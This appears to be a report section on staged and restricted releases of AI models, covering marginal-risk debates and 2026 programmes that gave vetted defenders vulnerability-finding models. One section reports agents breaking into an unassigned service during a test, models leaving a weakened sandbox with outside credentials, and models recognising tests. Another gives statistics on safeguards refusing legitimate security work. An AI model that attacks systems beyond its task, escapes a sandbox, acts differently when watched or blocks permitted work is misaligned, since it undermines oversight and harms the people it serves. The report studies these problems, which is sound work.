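The argument implies that when society adapts slowly, publication is more dangerous but a few months of delay achieve less, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Four months would not have taught the public to distrust a familiar voice, but that much time can be very useful when the danger is that a model finds flaws in software, because programmers can patch them. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about AI that imitates people, so their pessimism about defence doesn't automatically apply to models that find such flaws.

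### "Others will release it anyway"

The usual objection to withholding a model is that others will release the same thing anyway, so withholding achieves nothing. It needs several premises:

1. Another group will soon build a comparable system.
2. That group will make it available to the people the developer is worried about.
3. Those people will find it about as useful as the withheld system.
4. Nothing valuable can happen before then.
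5. The developer's decision doesn't affect what other groups do or when they do it.

The history of GPT-2 and its successors suggests that somebody will build a comparable system. It is less safe to assume that they will make it available, since DeepMind kept Gopher closed.

The substitute can also be weaker, more expensive or harder to use. Solaiman points out that ordinary home computers are unlikely to run the largest models. Amateurs may also have to wait for an easy interface. Solaiman and colleagues cite an app for making deepfakes and LOIC, a tool for flooding websites with traffic, as programs that let unskilled people do what had required expertise. They expected somebody to make such a tool for machine-written text eventually but could not predict when.

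It is therefore better to estimate A separately for each group of users. Suppose a developer plans to wait 12 months. A state agency rebuilds the system in 2 months, programmers can run an open copy after 4, and amateurs get a simple web page after 10. The protected periods are then 2, 4 and 10 months. Under the faster rate of repair, defenders have fixed 37% of the flaws before the agency can attack, 60% before the programmers can and 90% before the amateurs can. Someone who mainly fears states will think the delay nearly useless, unlike someone who mainly fears amateurs. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a delay only by the most capable wrongdoers, because many others have less talent and computing power.

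A delay is valuable if defenders use the time, and it can be valuable even if they don't. If a model would enable 1,000 frauds a month, a four-month delay prevents about 4,000, although it doesn't prevent any later ones. The delay also postpones the model's benefits. By the end of 2019, people were using GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry. People go without such benefits for as long as the developer waits, while much of the benefit of waiting ends when a substitute arrives. A developer that has chosen a long R therefore has good reason to reconsider once A has passed.

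The remaining premise, that the developer's decision doesn't influence anyone else, is probably the weakest. If it is false, the case for a delay could be stronger or weaker. Rivals learn from an announcement that a system is possible and worth building, so a developer that announces a model and then withholds it may shorten the time before a substitute appears. If an announcement raised the number of builders from three to six, the expected wait for a substitute would fall from 8 months to 4.

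There is little evidence that announcing a model leads others to copy it. Solaiman and colleagues found that people on public forums discussed misusing GPT-2 after the press coverage in February, and attributed this to the media attention. The discussion had declined by mid-May. But these people understood little about the technology, so their interest doesn't show that announcements lead anyone to build a copy. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI's papers brought forward the development of GPT-3-class models by about six months. This is more relevant, but it concerns technical publications rather than publicity. A developer could avoid the risk by saying nothing, but then defenders wouldn't know what to prepare for. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning suggests that an announcement helps defenders only if they wouldn't have anticipated the misuse themselves.

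Withholding a model can also encourage others to wait, as AI21 and Hugging Face did for a time in 2019. This may explain why Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore how likely someone else is to publish. They want each researcher to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

In the illustration, if one of six builders decides not to release, the expected wait for a substitute rises from 4 months to 4.8, or by about 24 days. If only two builders remain and one holds back, it rises from 12 months to 24. Restraint by any one of the six would achieve almost nothing, but restraint by five would make the wait six times as long. A developer can't make the other five go along, and if it follows the rule alone, it bears all the disadvantages of waiting in exchange for those 24 days. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is therefore a good one for people setting a common policy,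 but it is less convincing as a reason for one developer to ignore a substitute that is already available.

### The marginal-risk framework

Once a substitute exists, people can compare the new system with what is already available, without having to predict what others will do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for making this comparison for open-weight models. The table shows the steps with the paper's two worked examples.

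| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have tools that search for flaws automatically | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot produced over 100,000 images |
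| Describe the existing defences | Defenders find and patch flaws, pay for reports of them and protect systems in layers | Online platforms can remove known images |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful misuse | Vast numbers of images, and several incidents that clearly harmed people |
| Judge how easily new defences could help | Defenders can use the same models | Difficult, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
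| State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing the models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. They then applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though this didn't make the studies wrong. The gaps also helped to explain why researchers had argued past one another, since some had assessed the threat and others the defences.

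Whether an open release is riskier than an API, and by how much, depends on how well the API's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues cite research showing that people can get around these safeguards.

The software example is out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to find flaws automatically. In the government tests of 2026, the leading closed models gained full control using about half of the known Chrome flaws, while the open-weight Kimi K3 couldn't do so with any of them. The earlier finding of low risk now depends much more on the assumption that defenders will continue to have better tools than attackers can download.

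Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also can't make developers and social media platforms act together, even where it shows that they need to. Companies often neglect the groundwork the framework requires. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

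### What to compare a model with

Most of the criticism concerns the baseline with which one compares the new model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports measuring marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but says the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. It also says it is unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, or those that competitors are expected to release. If it includes expected systems, each company might behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

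*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, which assumes the technology of about 2023, with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Under a post-AI baseline, every new model can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. If each release is allowed to add 5% to the existing risk, twenty releases can multiply it by about 2.7. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection to judging each open-weight release against the last and calls the practice a "slippery slope".

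A fixed baseline avoids this drift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk of attacks such as ransomware against a small company, first assuming that AI plays no significant part and then assuming that all the attackers in the scenario make full use of it. The difference indicates how much risk AI adds in total. It doesn't show whether withholding one particular model would help, because that requires a comparison with the models people can get now. Both comparisons are useful, but a company causes confusion when it answers a question about total risk with a figure for its own small addition.

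Even comparing a new model with current ones is hard. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that developers increasingly have to test models that can tell a test from real use. A comparison on the day of release may therefore understate what the new model can do. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the leading closed ones, because no closed model then provides a baseline.

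A competitor's model is the most contested baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of 13 AI companies and found that at least six referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. OpenAI's policy allowed something similar but required the company to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

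Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can establish those facts. It would have to measure a rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, when developers struggle to measure their own, and it would have a commercial reason to underrate the rival's precautions. Even if companies judged each other accurately, the least careful one could set the standard for everyone, or many small reductions in safeguards could add up unnoticed. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would slow the decline but not stop it if the competitor then lowered its safeguards again.

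In a legal example, a worker has had jobs in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine, yet some courts would hold all the owners liable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining how much risk it would accept, partly because the company allows this kind of comparison with what would have happened anyway. No company scored as much as 25% on defining its acceptable risk in a way that outsiders could check.

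*marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the whole approach. It describes a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and raises the question of whether a second, equally careless laboratory would make this acceptable. It also points out that a developer can keep its marginal risk low at every stage by taking smaller steps. A commenter's calculation makes the problem look worse. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. The total risk is about 89%, and removing one developer lowers it only to about 86%.

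The calculation works like the one for six builders, in which one builder's restraint gained 24 days. The small figure is correct and relevant to a developer acting alone, but it isn't evidence that the overall situation is acceptable. The post's objection is therefore strongest against companies that use marginal risk to justify what the whole industry does, and weaker against Kapoor and colleagues, who asked whether open models made a particular kind of misuse worse.

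### When waiting still helps after a substitute has appeared

Williams and colleagues list conditions under which one company could lower its safeguards without changing the risk of misuse, if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards exists. The same conditions can help a developer decide whether to keep withholding a model after someone else has released one.

Even when a substitute is available, further delay can still prevent some misuse unless all three of the following conditions hold. First, people who would misuse the model must know about the substitute. They might instead turn to a famous but less capable model, in which case releasing a better one under a famous name helps them. Second, they must be able to switch to the substitute with little expense or effort, which is doubtful if it needs expensive hardware and the developer's own model would be available through a website.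 Third, the two models together must be no more useful to them than the substitute alone. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because models have different strengths and an attacker can use a different one for each part of a job.

Accidents are different because they happen to people who weren't looking for anything dangerous. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or worsens someone's mental illness does more harm the more people use it. Even if a little-known substitute has the same fault, releasing the chatbot to millions more people would still do harm, so a developer that can fix the fault has reason to wait.

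Defenders can also gain from further delay if they are still making progress and the substitute hasn't reached most attackers. In the example with three groups, an open copy appeared after 4 months but amateurs had to wait until month 10. Releasing an easy-to-use version in month 4 would have let amateurs attack with 40% of the flaws still open instead of 10%. This only works if defenders have access to the withheld system or something close to it. If they can learn as much from the public substitute, the developer can help them without releasing anything.

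OpenAI had few of these reasons left by September 2019. The Brown students' model was free, easy to run and already in the news. Work on detecting machine-written text continued, but OpenAI could have kept doing it after releasing its own model. A developer that keeps its model behind an API is in a better position because it can keep monitoring its users after a substitute appears, although anyone it bans can switch to the substitute.

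## Restricted access to models that can exploit software flaws

Delaying a model's release by a few months can help most against software flaws, because programmers can patch them in the meantime. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI built models that could find such flaws and write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Defenders need much the same skill as attackers, so a company that removed it from the model would have had little to offer defenders. Both companies staged their releases by who could use a model and which of its abilities each group could use, not by model size.

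### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic said this skill came from the model's general ability in programming and reasoning. If that is right, rivals who build better programming models will get the same skill without trying to copy Mythos.

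Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model. Eleven large organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Participants could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

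Anthropic set no date for the next stage. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test and improve these safeguards on a less capable Opus model, whereas OpenAI had used its smaller GPT-2 models to look for misuse. Setting a condition instead of a date lets a developer wait as long as necessary, but defenders can't tell how much time they have.

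### The June expansion and Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, after several weeks of work with the first partners, software maintainers, the security industry and the American government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the newcomers came from more than 15 countries and had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had hardly covered. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity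 program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic said it was hurrying because it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and it warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, defenders would have about 8 to 14 months from the April announcement.

The forecast will be hard to score, because Anthropic did not say how many companies would count as "many" and published no calculation behind the range. It also covers two separate events, since a company could build such a model and keep it behind safeguards, and most attackers would then still have to wait. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the need for its tools look urgent, but the forecast was plausible because OpenAI already had a model nearly as strong.

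About 200 organisations now had access or would get it once they met the security requirements. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools like these. It could not vet that many individually, as it had its first partners, so it needed either safeguards good enough for a general release or a way to share the model's results without giving access to the model.

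### Fable and Mythos

The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes two June releases built on one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had conservative safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had some restrictions removed, including those on cybersecurity, and went to a small group of partners. An American export-control directive soon interrupted access to both, and Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations.

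In GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI gave the public a weaker model and kept the stronger one. With Fable, the public uses the strong model on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) block its dangerous capabilities. Help Net Security reports that in the version released in November, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked cybersecurity requests instead. Anthropic can tighten or loosen the classifiers at any time, but if they fail, users can reach the dangerous capabilities because they already have access to the strong model.

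In August Anthropic began giving customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users instruct the model freely, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a patch or a security alert. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They received a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and a person had to approve the fixes, but they could not give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic was also working with security companies to put the model inside their products in the same way. A list of flaws is sensitive, so this arrangement still depends on customers scanning only code that they own.

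A second pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

### The vetting programme from October

Until 6 October, Anthropic ran two schemes. Glasswing gave organisations with critical software the Mythos models, and the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security professionals weaker models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company then merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. A summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), says that the higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security.

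- Defense Access is for work such as monitoring networks, responding to attacks and analysing malicious software. Individuals may apply, including independent researchers and people who maintain open-source software.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission.
- Specialized Access took over the existing members of Glasswing.

Participants have to let Anthropic keep records of their use for a time. Those with Defense Access also had until 15 December to adopt logins that resist phishing and to stop using API keys, which programs use in place of passwords. Anthropic's vetting would achieve little if somebody could steal an approved customer's password or key and use the model as that customer.

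Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing, it recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with the new Fable than with the previous one, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. On 30 November it extended access to Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams in the American public sector through AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud built for sensitive government work.

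By the time version 5.2 was released, little separated the restricted models from the public ones. One of Anthropic's tests measures how many already published vulnerabilities a model can find again. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% of them and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, which anybody can use, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. The models may have read about some of these flaws in training, so the scores could overstate how well they would find new ones. Still, on this test, Anthropic was already offering the public a model at least as skilled as one it had reserved for vetted users in September. Safeguards kept the public from using that skill, so they now largely served the purpose that withholding the model had served in April.

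### OpenAI's cyber models

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI chose a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview at the time with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, in which users could unlock more powerful abilities by passing stricter identity checks. OpenAI then released a series of models with fewer restrictions on security work, followed in September by its general flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

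| Month in 2026 | Model | First users |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Users approved for the highest tier |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber (preview) | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber (full version) | Trusted defenders, in a limited release |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved people and organisations |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days |
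| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Mozilla |

Each step came with a new model and usually with new conditions. In May OpenAI required stronger account security from individuals who used its most permissive models, and it continued to block requests for help with things like stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems. In August it made hardware security keys compulsory for every individual account, starting in September.

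By August, OpenAI was running these releases under Daybreak, an initiative that The Hacker News (2026) dates to May. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work and is meant for customers whose job includes writing exploits or testing systems by attacking them.

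Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, only days before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, OpenAI had delayed Astra because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities have a level called High and a higher one called Critical. The company judged GPT-5.6-Cyber to be only High but could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The Next Web points out that these ratings concern what a model can do and do not determine who may use it.

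OpenAI gives its Critical rating to systems that can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws without human help, according to ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber*. It rated Astra Critical at the start of September and began releasing it two days later, with a public version that refuses advanced requests about attacks, according to its announcements *Path to Astra* and *GPT-6 Astra*. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. It released that model to selected customers in the Daybreak Red tier, who by default could connect only from approved network addresses, and planned to extend access to the rest of the tier. The Critical rating delayed Astra and led to tighter conditions, but it did not keep either model from customers.

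### When the model itself leaves its task

Vetting customers does not stop a model from attacking systems that a trustworthy customer never asked it to attack. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation, inspired by the incident, that checks whether a model leaves alone a service outside its assignment. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of tests without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

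That is a large improvement, from about one failure in 18 tests to one in 1,400. But a customer who runs the model many thousands of times could still see several failures. The figure also holds only if the model behaves the same way outside a test. Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's preparations for cyber risks, admitted that models' ability to recognise tests remains a concern.

Anthropic found a similar improvement when it gave its models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. The models mostly could not complete the tasks without leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside it in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Anthropic also met the same difficulty, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic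 says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

By late May, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

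Anthropic gave much more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows what had happened to the serious flaws from that search as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found and rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
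| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that maintainers asked to receive without a check, so they are not simply a part of the 1,094.)

The checks are good evidence that Mythos Preview found real flaws, since more than 90% of the findings checked were confirmed. Its severity ratings were less reliable, because nearly a third of the real flaws turned out not to be serious. Nobody has published a similar check of the partners' 10,000 findings.

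Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic explained that it was still early in the industry's conventional 90-day wait before publishing a flaw, that some maintainers patch without announcing it, and that many were overloaded. Several said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers had also been receiving a flood of worthless bug reports written with AI.

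Anthropic concluded that progress on security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and that it now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and patch them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably leaves out the slowest cases, because flaws that are still unpatched have no repair time to include.

In the earlier example, defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. At that rate, they would have fixed about 29% in the 45 days between Glasswing's launch and the May update. Open-source maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, and about 1% of all the suspected serious flaws the model had flagged. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic reported the flaws gradually. The maintainers still seem to have been slower than the example's optimistic assumption, mostly because they had not yet been told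 about many of the flaws.

Companies that own their code did better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, users of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers.

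The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 6%. It also said the fixes covered less than 1% of all the flaws Glasswing had found. The second figure is misleading because it compares fixes in open-source projects with a total that includes flaws the partners found themselves. Mozilla alone fixed 271, nearly three times as many as the 97.

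Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) later gave a much larger figure, saying that some of the participants had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The organisations counted these themselves, and Anthropic did not publish how severe they were or what share had been fixed, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) notes. The figure shows that defenders used the model heavily, but not how much safer the software became.

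OpenAI's results fit Anthropic's view that patching is the bottleneck. In Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check what the models find and prepare repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 possible flaws in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches (69%), which covered only about a quarter of the findings. Supplying a tested repair with the report probably helps, though Patch the Planet had a different mix of flaws from Anthropic's project, and users may not have installed the accepted patches.

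The claims about GPT-6 Cyber are harder to assess. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in Firefox and wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relies on CyberScoop, says the software's owners had patched all of these flaws. ETV Bharat's report from the news agency ANI says instead that OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. Help Net Security says Mozilla had fixed many of the Firefox flaws. The more cautious accounts are more likely to be right, given how long such repairs took earlier in the year.

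Mozilla had searched Firefox with several generations of Claude before OpenAI's model found those 81 flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round had left fewer and subtler flaws, but that Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1 in comparable searches. Defenders who have fixed everything one model can find are fairly safe from attackers with that model, but not from attackers with its successor. They therefore need to spend part of the time gained from a delay on getting faster at fixing flaws, because the next model will find more.

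### The dispute over Mythos Preview's ability

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". He rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that journalists had repeated it uncritically. He was also suspicious of the data, because almost none of the flaws had a patch and Anthropic was asking the public to trust it about the details.

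Anthropic reasonably replies that publishing the details of a flaw before a patch exists would put users at risk, so the evidence necessarily comes late. For many flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a text but does not reveal it. When Anthropic later releases the full description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written the same description in April. Until then, the hash does not let anyone check how important the flaw is.

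Some evidence of the model's ability came from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in its browser with Mythos Preview as it had found two browser versions earlier with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The security company XBOW called Mythos Preview a significant step beyond all existing models on XBOW's own test. Anthropic selected these results for its update, and Mozilla's two searches covered different versions of the browser and may have differed in effort. Together, the results still make it likely that Mythos Preview was the best available model in April, at least at completing attacks.

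Mythos Preview did not stay far ahead for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Glasswing began. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws in recent tests, with Mythos narrowly ahead on one major test. By June, OpenAI claimed the lead on CyberGym, another test of these skills. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Mythos 5.

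Schneier's claim was therefore more accurate for May than for April. Anthropic acknowledged that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were less effective at exploiting them than its restricted model. OpenAI's quick arrival matters more for judging the delay than which company was slightly ahead. OpenAI had its own safeguards and vetting, so attackers did not automatically gain an unrestricted substitute. But from late April, the public's protection depended on OpenAI's precautions as well as Anthropic's.

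### Who benefits and who has to wait

A restricted release can also be commercially useful. The first partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so competitors outside the programme had reason to feel disadvantaged. When Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 into its partners' products in August, customers who could not get the model directly had a new reason to buy from those partners. Anthropic also made its caution the basis of a paid service, Claude Security.

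Both companies have spent money to address this concern. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and in August set up a $35 million fund for people who repair open-source software. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. Most of this support is credit for using the companies' own models, which costs them less than the stated value and wins them users. Anthropic also cut the price of Mythos by 68% between the Preview and version 5.2, to $8 and $40 per million tokens, which helps small defenders more reliably than a one-off grant.

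The question of who should choose the users is separate from the question of money. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for work on these large security projects. In November, both companies were still vetting their own customers.

Small maintainers were in a weak position at first. They could apply for Mythos Preview through a separate Anthropic scheme for open source, but most encountered it through the reports of flaws they received. Another tool that finds flaws is of limited use to an overloaded volunteer without someone to help fix them. Since October, small maintainers have been able to apply for Defense Access as individuals, and Anthropic names them among the intended users.

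Defenders outside the United States have had less steady access. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but after the suspension that summer Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. According to the Korean summary, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some vetted American organisations until October. The step on 30 November served only the American public sector.

Anthropic defends restricted access on the grounds that repairs to widely used software protect people everywhere, including those who never had access to the model. This is true of an operating system or a browser, but software that only one foreign hospital or ministry uses benefits much less, because nobody in the programme has a reason to search its code.

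### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

A classifier has to assess a request by its text, and a defender testing a system may make the same request as an attacker. Anthropic says its public models block most cybersecurity work. Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models.

In the clearest published measurement, OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as developing exploits, and counted how many they carried out. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5%. The same model completed 2.0% for approved users of Daybreak Blue, so approval made almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. OpenAI chose requests that its general model was likely to refuse, so the test is a poor guide to everyday tasks, for which OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue. In November,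 Astra under Daybreak Blue still refused every task in another advanced test, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%.

OpenAI lets people who need such help apply for Daybreak Red. Anthropic's equivalent, Red Team Access, is closed to individuals, so an independent researcher who tests systems this way has to join an organisation or use something else. Anthropic's 60% drop in blocks should help people who don't want to apply for access. But without a count of how many of the old blocks were mistakes, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more accurate blocking and how much from looser limits.

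Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. That complaint is stronger the more capable those models are. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model in July, was still far behind the leading American models at attacking the Chrome browser.

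## How far downloadable models lag behind restricted ones

The time a restricted release gives defenders depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Estimates of that lag published in 2026 range from three to nine months. In September 2026, two months after the government tests of Kimi K3, Anthropic reported that another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview.

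### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, a tester chooses a set of tasks and gives them to several closed models with known release dates. The tester then gives an open-weight model the same tasks under the same conditions, and looks for the first closed model that did at least as well:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model to match its score

The Chinese company Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. On a set of short hacking tasks, it scored about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out in February, a lag of four months. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

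Defenders can learn from a lag how long ago closed models reached a given level, but not how much those models have improved since. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that British government testers had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched neither jump. Its lag on the short tasks was still only four months, because the calculation ignores closed models' progress after February.

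The method also needs scores for older closed models. A tester who compares only the current best open and closed models gets a difference in points, which can't be converted into months.

### The AISI study of July 2026

Both results for GLM-5.2 come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the first public analysis of this lag by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

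The short tasks covered skills such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suited a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years of it, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the leading models of February at all four levels, though the hardest level had too few tasks to reveal a small difference. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

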